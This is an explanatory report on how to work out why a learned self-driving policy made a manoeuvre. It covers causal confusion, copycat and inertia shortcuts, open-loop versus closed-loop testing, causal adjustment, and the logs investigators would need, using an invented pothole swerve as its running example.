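# Explaining why a learned driving policy made a manoeuvre: intent and incidental cues

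## What a driving policy is and what "why did it do that?" asks

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving car that turns sensor measurements into a planned path, or into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. In many current vehicles it is a neural network, and its behaviour comes more from training on recorded driving than from rules engineers wrote. Engineers can log every number the network computes and still not know why the car swerved, because the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent. Explaining a manoeuvre means finding out which things in the scene caused it and whether they were relevant to driving. Sometimes engineers can also infer what outcome the manoeuvre served.

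In a hypothetical case, a car controlled by a learned policy is travelling at 50 km/h and moves 0.60 m to the left within 2 seconds. A pothole lies in the path of its right wheels, and another car in the right-hand lane is driving 0.3 m from the lane line. A careful human might have made the same move to avoid the pothole or to give the other car more room, and a video of the event would fit both explanations.

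The two explanations predict different behaviour. If the car swerved because of the pothole, it will swerve there again even when the right-hand lane is empty, and it will drive straight on once the hole is filled. If it swerved because of the neighbouring car, filling the hole will make no difference, and on an empty road its right wheels will go into the hole at 50 km/h.

### From sensors to steering

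According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, a learned planner processes data from cameras and lidar (a laser range sensor), summarises the surroundings and outputs a trajectory. The trajectory is the car's path, with timing, for the next few seconds. A controller then works out the steering and pedal commands that keep the car on it.

The trajectory is usually a list of waypoints, each a position (x, y) that the car should reach at a set time. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how some policies instead output a steering angle, a throttle value and a brake value directly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that trajectories have become the usual choice in research, partly because software can check a path for collisions and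 lane departures before the car follows it. At ten waypoints per second, the invented swerve is a list of 20 points over about 28 m of road. An explanation has to account for the sideways offset in those points, which grows from zero to 0.60 m.

Policies differ in what information reaches the planner, and this determines which explanations are possible. In one design, a perception system detects vehicles, pedestrians and lane lines, and the planner receives only a description of these objects, with no image. The robotaxi company Motional and researchers at MIT worked with a planner of this kind in Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. Such a planner cannot respond directly to anything the perception system leaves out. Guan and colleagues warn that compact object descriptions may miss road texture and small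 obstacles, and a pothole is arguably both. If the swerving car has this design and its object list has no entry for holes, the pothole is very unlikely to explain the swerve. It could do so only through its effect on a listed object, such as a car ahead that had just steered round the same hole.

An end-to-end network learns to turn camera images into a driving path as a single task. The term is now used loosely. Many end-to-end systems keep internal maps or object descriptions, and Guan and colleagues apply the term to any system whose parts learn together to improve the final driving output. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) point out in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that an engineer can trace an error to the module where it began in a pipeline of separate modules, whereas a single network hides its origin. In the invented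 swerve, the hole, the neighbouring car, its shadow and any damp patch on the asphalt all enter the network as pixels, so all of them remain possible causes.

A vision-language-action model also produces text. Its core is a network trained on images and language together, with an added part that produces the driving action. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, describes one such model. It takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, then writes a reasoning trace that describes the scene and what the car should do. It then outputs 64 waypoints at ten per second, covering 6.4 seconds of driving. The waypoints depend on the text, but they also depend directly on the images. A sentence such as "moving left to avoid the pothole" could therefore accompany the swerve without having caused it.

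There may also be no written reasoning for a given manoeuvre. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, a later, smaller model with two billion parameters, designed for the car's onboard computer. It writes out its reasoning only when needed, which saves computation in routine driving. NVIDIA reports that the model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from pixels to a trajectory.

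### Learning from recorded drivers, and testing the result

Most policies learn by imitation, that is, by training to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, collects N recorded moments. For each moment i it has the sensor data oᵢ and the path τᵢ that the human then drove. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, so as to shrink the average gap between the human's path and the path π_θ(oᵢ) that the policy plans from the same data. In one common form the quantity to minimise is

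L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(oᵢ) − τᵢ‖²

This sum does not account for why the human steered. Suppose a driver in one recording moved 0.60 m to the left to miss a hole. A policy that plans the same 0.60 m scores perfectly on that recording, whether the hole, the neighbouring car or a shadow led to the plan. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that, for models that learn by imitation, the objective is only a proxy for whatever motivated the expert. Any feature that predicts the human's action will lower the error, so a policy can come to rely on features that merely coincided with the action instead of those that caused it. Researchers call this failure causal confusion.

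Some developers add reinforcement learning, in which the policy drives in simulation and is rewarded for good results. NVIDIA credits this step with a 48.9% gain in driving performance over the best version of its model trained without it. Because the rewards depend on what happens to the car, the policy learns from the consequences of its own driving, which a recording of someone else's driving cannot show.

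The two main forms of testing are open-loop, which compares the policy's planned trajectory with a recording, and closed-loop, in which the policy drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect what happens next. *DriveE2E* (2025) distinguishes them by what moves the other road users and where the car's observations come from. In an open-loop test, both come from the recording. In a typical closed-loop test, software steers the other vehicles and the simulator generates new observations as the car moves. *DriveE2E* is a hybrid, with simulated observations but other vehicles that repeat their recorded paths. In such a hybrid, the neighbouring car in the invented swerve would stay 0.3 m from the line whatever the policy did.

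The two kinds of test can rank systems very differently. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven driving systems. The correlation between a system's distance from the recorded path and its closed-loop score was −0.36, where a value close to −1 would mean that smaller distances went with better driving. With seven systems, −0.36 is indistinguishable from chance. The system with the smallest distance, 0.73 m, had the second-worst closed-loop score. An open-loop score that checks for collisions, road edges and progress did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though across only eight systems.

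The same thing happens when developers update a single planner. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), the updated planner had lower open-loop error than the original in 6 of 12 runs, but it did worse on all four closed-loop measures in all 12.

There are several reasons for the gap. A recorded path is one driver's choice among several acceptable ones, so an open-loop test can penalize a safe alternative. Open-loop tests also don't show how small errors grow. A policy that drifts 20 cm in closed loop soon faces a view that no human driver in the recordings had, and it may respond by drifting further. Wang and colleagues recount earlier work in which a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, and nothing about the scene, reached top open-loop scores on a standard dataset. A close match with human driving is therefore weak evidence that a policy responded to the right things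 in the scene. Closed-loop results are better evidence of good driving, but they also measure what the car did without showing why it did it.

### Three meanings of "why"

"Why did it swerve?" can mean "What in the scene triggered the movement?" Experiments on a policy address this meaning most directly. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) cites a short list of questions, all about triggers, that an explanation should be able to answer: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently.

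"Why did it do that?" can also be a question about the movement's purpose. The car may have moved to keep a wheel out of a pothole or to keep clear of a car in the next lane, and someone could know exactly which pixels changed the trajectory without knowing which of these outcomes the movement served. Or the question can be about what in the recordings or rewards used for training produced a habit of moving left in scenes like this one. Perhaps the recorded drivers steered round potholes, and perhaps they mostly did so on busy roads, where there was nearly always a car in the next lane.

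Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose tests show that the neighbouring car triggered the invented swerve. The policy may still have learned to swerve from drivers who were avoiding holes, and may have linked the swerve to the traffic around them instead. In that case, the drivers had a purpose that the policy did not learn.

This report uses four terms to distinguish these matters. The *target* is the thing in the scene that gives a good reason for the manoeuvre, such as the pothole in the wheel's path. A scene can contain more than one candidate target. For example, a car 0.3 m from the lane line is also a fair reason to move over a little.

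An *indicator* is sound evidence of a hazard but not the hazard itself. Brake lights ahead are the standard example. They come on because the driver in front is braking, so a policy that slows down for them is behaving correctly.

An *incidental cue* influences the policy only because it accompanied the action in training, and it gives no reason for the action. Suppose that many of the recorded swerves happened on one tree-lined street with potholes. Tree shadows across the lane would then predict swerving in the recordings, and a policy might move left for a shadow on smooth asphalt. Brake lights and tree shadows can be equally good predictors in the training data, but in the real world braking causes brake lights to come on, while shadows have no causal link to potholes.

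*Intent* is the outcome a manoeuvre is meant to achieve. Without using the formal definitions of intention, we can recognise it in practice by checking whether the manoeuvre changes when something else secures that outcome or makes it impossible. Suppose the invented car approaches the same pothole from 0.60 m further left, so that its right wheels will miss the hole anyway. The car should now go straight if it swerves in order to miss the hole, but it will move left again, for no benefit, if the sight of a hole simply triggers a leftward movement. If the hole instead spans the whole lane, swerving within the lane no longer helps, and a policy that steers to protect the wheels should brake. Intent in this sense describes a pattern in behaviour and doesn't imply that the network deliberates or experiences anything.

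A correct manoeuvre can have a wrong cause. Training and most tests check the path, and many causes can lead to the same path as long as the target and the cues that usually accompany it appear together. The error stays hidden until they appear separately, for instance when the invented car meets a pothole on an empty road. Other parts of the vehicle can also hide the policy's errors. Kenny and colleagues describe a test car that stopped for a cyclist. Its learned planner had no input for cyclists, and rule-based systems had done the braking.

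### Who needs the answer

In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) imagines a driver, a passenger and an engineer all asking why the same car stopped. Each needs a different kind of answer. A safety driver, who sits behind the wheel of a test vehicle to take over if necessary, needs to predict what the car will do. Handovers of control usually last a few seconds, according to Atakishiyev and colleagues, which leaves no time for analysis, so it helps to know beforehand what triggers a manoeuvre. MIT News notes that someone who knew that the planner was ignoring cyclists could slow down or switch to manual control sooner. A wrong belief about the trigger does harm because it leads to wrong predictions. Tomov recalls an operator who blamed a traffic cone for repeated stops, until researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped.

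The engineer has to change the policy, so how training produced the behaviour matters as much as what triggered it. If the perception system never reports potholes, more recordings of drivers avoiding them will not help the planner much. If it reports them, but they nearly always appeared alongside heavy traffic in training, the obvious thing to try is adding recordings of potholes on empty roads.

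Passengers mostly want a brief explanation of what the manoeuvre was for. Zablocki and colleagues review user studies in which explanations built more trust when given before the action than after it, and others in which too much information made people anxious. They also warn that an explanation produced after the fact may be chosen for how well it persuades, and a passenger cannot check it. The explanation "avoiding a pothole" would reassure the passenger in the invented car even if the neighbouring car had caused the swerve.

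A crash investigator has more time and must meet a stricter standard. In the view of Zablocki and colleagues, courts, regulators and insurers need exhaustive, precise explanations and may also ask for the training and validation data. If the invented car had hit a cyclist on its left, "it was avoiding a pothole" would be a claim about both trigger and purpose. Liability could depend on that claim, and the investigator would have to establish each part separately.

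## How training leads a policy to react to incidental cues

Some of the incidental cues a policy picks up from recordings depend on where the recordings were made, like the tree shadows described earlier. Others are side effects of the driver's own actions, which appear in every recording and are harder to remove.

### A light that follows the brake

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain causal confusion with an imaginary car. A camera inside it films both the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, a pedestrian steps out, the driver brakes and the light comes on. The light stays on while the driver holds the pedal down, so it is lit in almost every frame of braking. Pedestrians vary in size, clothing and position, but the light always looks the same and appears in the same corner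 of the picture. A network can therefore reach a low training error by braking when the light is on. It will do just as well on recordings held back for testing, because the light followed the brake in those too.

Then the policy drives. A pedestrian steps out, but the lamp is off because nothing has braked yet. In training an unlit lamp went with not braking, so the policy carries on and the lamp stays off. A second policy, trained on the same pictures with the dashboard covered, has to use the pedestrian and drives well. The symptom to look for is that extra information makes the policy worse. (The brake lights of a car ahead are different, because they are an indicator of a hazard.)

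The car example is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues tested the same structure in five simulated tasks. These were MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each task, one network received the usual observation and another also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and both versions reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. When they had to act, the networks trained with the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's held-out moves better but scored lower in play.

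For driving, the paper cites results that Dequan Wang and co-workers obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two policies with the same architecture received an overhead view of the road, and one of them also received the car's past path.

| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
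| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The collision figures vary enough that the two ranges overlap, and a 2019 experiment in a game is little evidence of how common the problem is in current cars. But the result matches the pattern in the Atari games, because the policy that predicted the recordings better drove worse.

### Context that affects both the view and the action

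A causal graph describes what has gone wrong. Let S be what the policy perceives, Y the expert's action and C the context of the scene. An arrow runs from S to Y because drivers react to what they see. Arrows also run from C to both S and Y, making C a confounder, because the context affects both what is in view and what the driver does. In the dashboard example, C is the driver's braking a moment earlier, which lit the lamp and also made it likely that the driver would still be braking now.

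Training on recordings estimates P(Y|S), the probability that the driver brakes (Y) given what is in view (S). This probability combines the effect of S on the driver with everything the context (C) contributes. P(Y|do(S)) is the probability that the driver would brake if someone set S directly without changing C, for example by covering the lamp.

An invented table shows how much the two can differ. A yellow warehouse stands beside a busy crossing and is also visible from some stretches of open road. The recordings contain 1,000 moments.

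| Context C | Warehouse S | Moments | Driver brakes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | In view | 160 | 128 | 80% |
| Crossing | Not in view | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Open road | In view | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Open road | Not in view | 720 | 36 | 5% |

Within each context, drivers braked equally often whether or not the warehouse was in view. When the contexts are combined, the building looks like a strong reason to brake, because drivers braked in 132 of the 240 moments with it in view (55%) and in 68 of the 760 without it (8.9%).

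The adjustment formula, which Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, take from the causal theory of Judea Pearl, separates the two effects:

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_c P(Y | S = s, C = c) · P(C = c)

The adjusted braking rate is the average of the rates in each context, weighted by how common each context is overall. Of the 1,000 moments, 200 are at the crossing, so the adjusted rate with the warehouse in view is 0.80 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.20. With the warehouse out of view, it is also 0.20. The unadjusted rate with the warehouse in view was as high as 55% because two thirds of those moments were at the crossing.

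These numbers describe the human drivers, who never braked because of the warehouse. But if a policy trained to match P(Y|S) uses the warehouse to predict braking, then the warehouse does cause the policy to brake, and painting it grey might stop the policy from braking. An engineer can learn from the recordings alone that a cue was incidental for the drivers, but not whether this policy uses it.

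The formula also needs data that may not exist. The data must include C, C must cover everything that influences both S and Y, and each context must include moments with and without the cue. If the warehouse were visible only from the crossing, the third row of the table would be empty and we could not compute the sum. Similarly, for the invented swerve, if every pothole in the training recordings came with a car in the next lane, reweighting those recordings could not show which of the two the drivers were avoiding.

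De Haan and colleagues measured, in bits, how much information each input in MountainCar gave about the expert's action. The two true causes scored 0.377 and 0.707. The previous action, an incidental input, scored 0.654, well above one of the true causes. When they held the previous moment fixed, the scores dropped to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027. By that test none of the three inputs was a cause, because the previous moment had already determined nearly everything about the current one. They concluded that the learner has to intervene to identify the true causes.

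### Habits that keep coming back

Human drivers rarely change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next. If a driver brakes once, for three seconds, during a minute recorded at ten moments per second, a policy that repeats the driver's previous action is right at 598 of the 600 moments. It is wrong only when the driver starts to brake and when the driver lets go. Researchers call learning this shortcut the copycat problem. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) gives an example in which a pedestrian comes into view and the expert brakes at once, but the copycat brakes late or not at all. The paper distinguishes this from overfitting, the ordinary failure in which a network memorises its training data, since the shortcut also works on new recordings.

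Leaving past actions out of the input doesn't necessarily help. According to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021), imitators commonly learn to recover them from a sequence of recent observations. For example, a few frames are enough to show that the car is slowing down. A policy needs several frames to tell how fast a cyclist is moving, but many earlier studies had found that policies given past frames drove worse than those given only the current one.

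The inertia problem is a special case in which the policy copies standing still. A car that was stationary a tenth of a second ago is nearly always stationary now, so zero speed predicts staying put very well. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, describe cars that stop at a traffic light and often never set off again. They credit the observation to Codevilla and colleagues (2019), who traced it to spurious correlations. While the car is stopped, the policy keeps receiving the zero-speed input that leads it to keep the car stopped.

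The car's own speed is harder to classify. A planner needs it, because a car at 50 km/h will cover about 14 m in the next second whatever the scene contains. Speed becomes a shortcut when the policy extrapolates the car's current motion and hardly uses information about the road.

Other vehicles can also be misleading cues. In recordings, the car in front usually stops at a red light and the recorded car stops behind it. A policy could learn to copy the car in front and pay little attention to the signal. It would then follow a driver through a red light, or lack the cue it relies on when it is first in the queue. This example is hypothetical, but Tang and colleagues describe a similar problem. If other cars brake mostly at intersections, a policy may learn to slow down for the intersection itself. It would then slow at empty intersections and react sluggishly when a car brakes elsewhere.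 The car in front is still a sound indicator of many hazards, so the mistake is to rely on it when the manoeuvre should depend on something else.

### How a low error hides the problem

Held-out recordings come from the same kind of drivers and roads as the training data, so a cue that predicted the action in training also predicts it in the test. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network with no camera or lidar input and tested it on nuScenes, a widely used dataset of about 1,000 scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. The network received the car's last four positions, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. Its planned paths were on average 0.29 m from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 m for VAD-Base, the best camera-based planner in the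 comparison.

The small network collided slightly more often, in 0.19% of samples against 0.14%, but that is a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819. Its developers call it an impractical toy. Its input also contained a hint about the future, because the command was based on where the driver went next. Moving more than 2 m to one side within three seconds counted as a turn, so the invented 0.60 m swerve would carry the command "go straight".

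A toy that ignores the scene doesn't prove that serious planners ignore it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested that by corrupting the inputs of VAD-Base itself. ("Ego status" means the car's own speed, acceleration and turning rate.)

| Input to VAD-Base | Mean distance from human path | Collisions | Paths crossing the road edge |
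|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

With blank images, the planner could not detect a single object, yet its path was on average only 9 cm further from the human driver's. This finding is more serious than the speed results, because any planner that receives a false speed should put its waypoints in the wrong places. But the average obscures the fact that the cameras were contributing in some scenes, since blank images raised collisions by more than half and road-edge crossings by half. Those scenes were a minority. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the data was straight driving, and a rule that carried on at the current speed was off by 0.83 m on average.

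Rare manoeuvres have little effect on the average error. If one recording in 1,000 contains a 0.60 m swerve, a policy that misses it completely adds at most 0.6 mm to that average.

### Retraining, and what each remedy assumes

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues proposed is to try out different hypotheses about what matters. They split the observation into n separate factors, each of which may or may not be a cause of the expert's action. That gives 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. A single network learns to act under all of them, with a list of ones and zeros, G, that switches factors on and off:

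π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the list of factors, and ⊙ multiplies each one by its switch. After training, the method searches for the best setting of the switches. It can run the policy under different settings and compare the rewards, or ask the expert what to do in the states where the policy's actions differ most between settings. With 30 factors, Pong had more than a billion possible settings, so the method estimates a score for each factor instead of testing every combination.

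In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the true causes. Asking the expert also worked in both tasks but failed on the Atari games. The method assumes that the factors are separate. When the researchers mixed the MountainCar inputs together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert answers. The method also assumes that someone can safely run an unfinished policy or question the expert. The researchers tested the solution only in these simplified tasks and left realistic driving to future work.

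A simpler option is to hide the suspect input. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reports that ChauffeurNet, an early imitation-learning planner, randomly dropped the car's past motion during training so that the network couldn't depend on it. De Haan and colleagues also tried random dropping. It helped in MountainCar and Hopper, though much less than their own method, and in only one of the three Atari games. Dropping an input assumes that the policy can manage without it, and Tang and colleagues object that it removes useful speed information along with the shortcut. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) tried an adversarial training method to keep the policy from copying past actions. It worked well when the input was a short list of numbers, but the paper reports no significant improvement with images, which most driving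 policies use.

Hiding an input is safer if there is a test for which inputs to hide. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the state in which each demonstration starts. They keep an observed feature if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to the expert's later actions, and they mask it otherwise. They prove that this never masks a true cause, provided that the causal relations stay the same over time, the expert isn't fooled by spurious features, the expert reacts within a known period and the probabilities vary smoothly. They don't prove that it masks every incidental feature, so some may remain. Their experiments used a balancing pole and a simulated robot arm. Applying the method to a car would require recording human drivers from many deliberately chosen starting positions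 and speeds.

Samsami and colleagues tested their remedy on driving in the CARLA simulator. Their system compresses the scene into 128 variables and keeps those whose past values improve the prediction of the car's speed, a criterion known as Granger causality. Only two variables met it. Compared with earlier methods, inertia failures fell by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%. Both figures matter because a policy that just drives more boldly will get stuck less but crash more. However, Granger causality tests prediction, so it identifies causes only if the variables include everything that influences speed. If the system has no variable for the traffic light, a variable for something that usually accompanies a green light could pass the test instead.

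CausalVAD, which Tang and colleagues released in March 2026, builds an approximation of the adjustment formula into VAD. A trained copy of VAD first processes all the training data, and an algorithm groups its internal descriptions of objects, map elements and moving road users into 10, 3 and 6 clusters respectively. Each cluster centre represents a typical context. A new planner is then trained from scratch. At several points, it estimates the part of a description that is predictable from these contexts alone and subtracts some of it. For example, if the planner predicts that a bus will go straight because the lane is straight, the subtraction should make the bus's actual sideways movement easier to detect.

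CausalVAD reduced the average distance from the human path from 0.74 m to 0.54 m and collisions from 0.44% to 0.11%, compared with VAD-tiny, a small version of the same planner. With the speed input set to zero, CausalVAD's error was 4.80 m and VAD-tiny's was 6.94 m. These are open-loop scores, which reward shortcuts, so the closed-loop results deserve more weight, and they are more modest. On the Bench2Drive simulator, the success rate rose from 14.18% to 19.42%, while DriveMoE, a planner designed for closed-loop driving, reached 48.64%. Setting the speed input to zero cut CausalVAD's success rate to 4.54%.

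Tang and colleagues describe the method as an approximation and say it doesn't prove that the causal effects can be identified. It assumes that the influence of context adds to the rest of the signal, so that subtraction removes it. It also assumes that the clusters capture the contexts that matter. The clusters come from a planner that had already learned from the biased recordings, and there may not be one for, say, busy roads with potholes. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), an earlier paper with some of the same authors, took the more direct approach of processing the scene and the car's own motion separately before combining them. That targets the speed shortcut but wouldn't address reliance on cues such as a warehouse or a shadow.

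None of this helps much if the driver reacted to something no sensor recorded. Pfrommer and colleagues mention a driver who hears a horn that a camera-only policy can't detect. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, point out that without further assumptions it is generally impossible to recover the expert's policy when such hidden factors exist. They look for a policy π that satisfies

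E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

where a_t is the recorded action, h_t is the history up to now and h_{t−k} is the history up to k steps ago. In words, nothing in the older history should predict the policy's remaining error. This removes the effect of disturbances such as gusts of wind, as long as they simply add to the action and die away within k steps. For things only the expert could see, the policy has to make do with whatever the history reveals about them. The experiments did not include driving.

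Learning by acting avoids some of these difficulties. De Haan and colleagues found that GAIL, an imitation method that practises in the simulator and compares its behaviour with the expert's, learned about equally well with and without the misleading input. On the Hopper task it needed about 1,500 practice runs. Reinforcement learning for driving also learns by acting, so it needs a simulator that reproduces situations where the cue and the real cause occur separately. If every simulated pothole has a car beside it, practice won't correct a policy that reacts to the wrong one.

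*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) calls shortcut learning an open challenge, even for models that reason in text. It notes that better driving scores from vision-language models could come from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts in the language itself, and that standard driving metrics can't distinguish the two.

All these remedies produce a new policy, but they don't show what caused the old one to make a particular swerve. Finding that out requires editing the scene or auditing the finished planner with a method such as CADET.

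### Suspects for an investigator

For the invented swerve, the known habits of imitation-trained policies suggest several things to check besides the pothole:

- The car's own motion in the preceding second or two. If it was already drifting left, the policy may have continued a movement that began for another reason.
- The speed input, especially if it was wrong or if the swerves in the training recordings happened at similar speeds.
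- Nearby vehicles, including the car in the right-hand lane and any car ahead that had just moved over.
- The place: a building, a pattern of shadows or a road layout that was common where the recorded drivers swerved.
- Any trace of the car's own actions in the sensor data, such as a dashboard light or the tilt of the camera under braking.
- Something the recorded drivers could hear or already knew, for which a visible feature may now be standing in.

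## Establishing what happened and listing rival explanations

An investigator can rule out some of these explanations from the car's logs before running any new tests. The logs may show that the learned policy did not make the swerve, in which case studying the policy's training or inputs would waste time.

### Which component acted

Several things besides the policy can cause a manoeuvre. A rule-based safety layer may replace the planned trajectory if it breaks a rule, such as a minimum gap to other vehicles. The controller may follow the trajectory badly. A person may also take the wheel. Under the UN rules for automated lane keeping, which MarkLines reproduces, the driver can override the system at any time.

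To find out what moved the car left, the investigator compares the signals in the order the car produces them: the policy's planned trajectory, the trajectory after the safety layer, the steering command, and the measured steering angle together with the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. The component to examine is the first one whose output moves left. If the policy planned to go straight and the safety layer's output bends left, the safety layer made the decision. If every signal up to and including the steering command is straight, the cause may be the driver, a gust of wind or the slope of the road. An investigator who skips this step can look for the cause in the wrong component, as with the test car that braked for a cyclist its learned planner had no input for.

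The signals also need a common clock, because the components react to one another. A policy that replans ten times a second starts each plan from the car's current position. If the driver nudges the wheel left, the next plan will start further left and may look like the policy's own swerve. Without a common clock, an investigator can't tell that the driver moved first.

### When the plan changed

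The next step is to find the first plan that departs from lane-keeping. Suppose the policy in the invented case normally plans paths within 0.05 m of the lane centre on this road. In that case, the swerve began with the first plan to go outside that range, which may come a few tenths of a second before the car visibly swerves.

The policy made that plan from slightly older images. If it needs 0.2 seconds to process them, the car was 2.8 m further back when the camera took them. Anything that entered the sensors' view after that cannot have started the swerve. A cyclist who rode out of a side street 0.1 seconds after those images did not trigger it, but may have made a later plan swing wider.

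*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to simulated crashes. Its explanations leave out any obstacle the car had not observed before crashing. Those obstacles stay in the simulation, since a car that takes a different path after an edit might hit one.

Timing can rule out a possible cause only if the policy had no information about it before the manoeuvre began. A policy that receives several past frames may react to something that has since gone out of view, and a map can give it information about a junction it hasn't reached. A distant pothole may be in the picture but cover too few pixels for the network to detect, so the investigator has to estimate when it became detectable.

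### Replaying the input

Some policies can plan different trajectories from identical input. A model may pick its trajectory or reasoning text at random from a range of likely ones, and parallel arithmetic on a graphics chip can add tiny differences. The investigator therefore runs the logged input through the same version of the policy many times and counts the swerves. In the invented case, it is reasonable to count any planned move of at least 0.30 m to the left within 2 seconds, which is half the size of the original swerve.

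If the policy swerves in 188 of 200 replays, the response is stable and something in the input should explain it. If it swerves in only 14, it usually drives straight on from this input. No feature of the scene can then explain why it swerved this time instead of driving straight on, because the scene was the same in every replay. The 7% rate would still be worth investigating if the rate on similar roads is close to zero.

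Even if none of the 200 replays swerves, the true swerve rate could be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, all 200 replays would finish without a swerve about one time in twenty. The log may also be missing something the policy had at the time, such as its memory of earlier frames.

Replaying the whole drive in a simulator introduces further variation. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) cites a report that the pedestrian controllers in the CARLA simulator are non-deterministic. If a simulated pedestrian walks differently on each run, the car may drive differently too, even if its policy is deterministic.

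### What the recorders keep

An exact replay requires all the sensor data that reached the policy, the car's speed and past motion, the route command, any map data and the policy's memory. It also requires the software version and, if the policy samples randomly, the random seed. To identify which component produced the manoeuvre, the log must also contain the output of each stage.

Recording rules require much less. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth do.

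The new framework includes a recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving, which TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* compares to an aircraft's black box. It logs whether the automated system was in control, when an emergency manoeuvre began and whether the system asked a person to take over. These entries help to establish whether the person or the automated system made a manoeuvre, but not whether the policy or the safety layer produced it, because both belong to the automated system.

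GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, adds vehicle dynamics and sensor information around triggering events such as collisions, but does not mention planned trajectories. A correction to the draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires images from 7 seconds before the event to 7 seconds after it. The negotiators changed the recording specifications again in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), so the final interval may differ.

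Because the hypothetical swerve ended without a collision, it might not trigger any such recording. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the negotiators were still discussing near misses in March 2026 as part of a second phase. A group at the UN's telecommunications agency had already proposed a minimum set of data for investigating near misses (ITU, 2022).

Sources disagree about how much data a recorder should keep. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) recommends keeping the 5 seconds before an event and finds no evidence that a longer recording would change any crash analysis. A car at 50 km/h travels 69 m in 5 seconds. But King's College London's *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026), a press release about work by Elimelech and colleagues, suggests that an object the car detected miles earlier can start the chain of events that ends in a collision. CLEPA's *Automated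 driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), which presents the view of car-parts suppliers, warns that storing non-essential data will raise costs.

Balcombe (2021) presented survey results about a hypothetical crash in which a driverless car hits a girl with no witnesses, and 96% of respondents expected the car to have a record of whether it had detected her. Such a record would not show whether detecting her affected the car's path. To find that out, an outside investigator will usually need the developer's logs and a working copy of the policy.

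### Why left, and not what else?

The question "Why did the car swerve?" is incomplete until someone specifies what the car could have done instead. Philosophers call the event the fact and the alternative the foil, and which causes answer the question depends on the foil.

Suppose the invented policy was reacting to the pothole and would have gone round it on either side. The pothole explains why the car went left rather than straight on. The neighbouring car may explain why it went left rather than right. The training recordings may explain why it steered rather than braked, if most drivers in them steered round holes. If a van ahead had been hiding the hole, the van's departure explains why the car swerved then rather than a second earlier, but not why it went left. One investigator could therefore name the pothole as the cause and another the neighbouring car, and both could be right.

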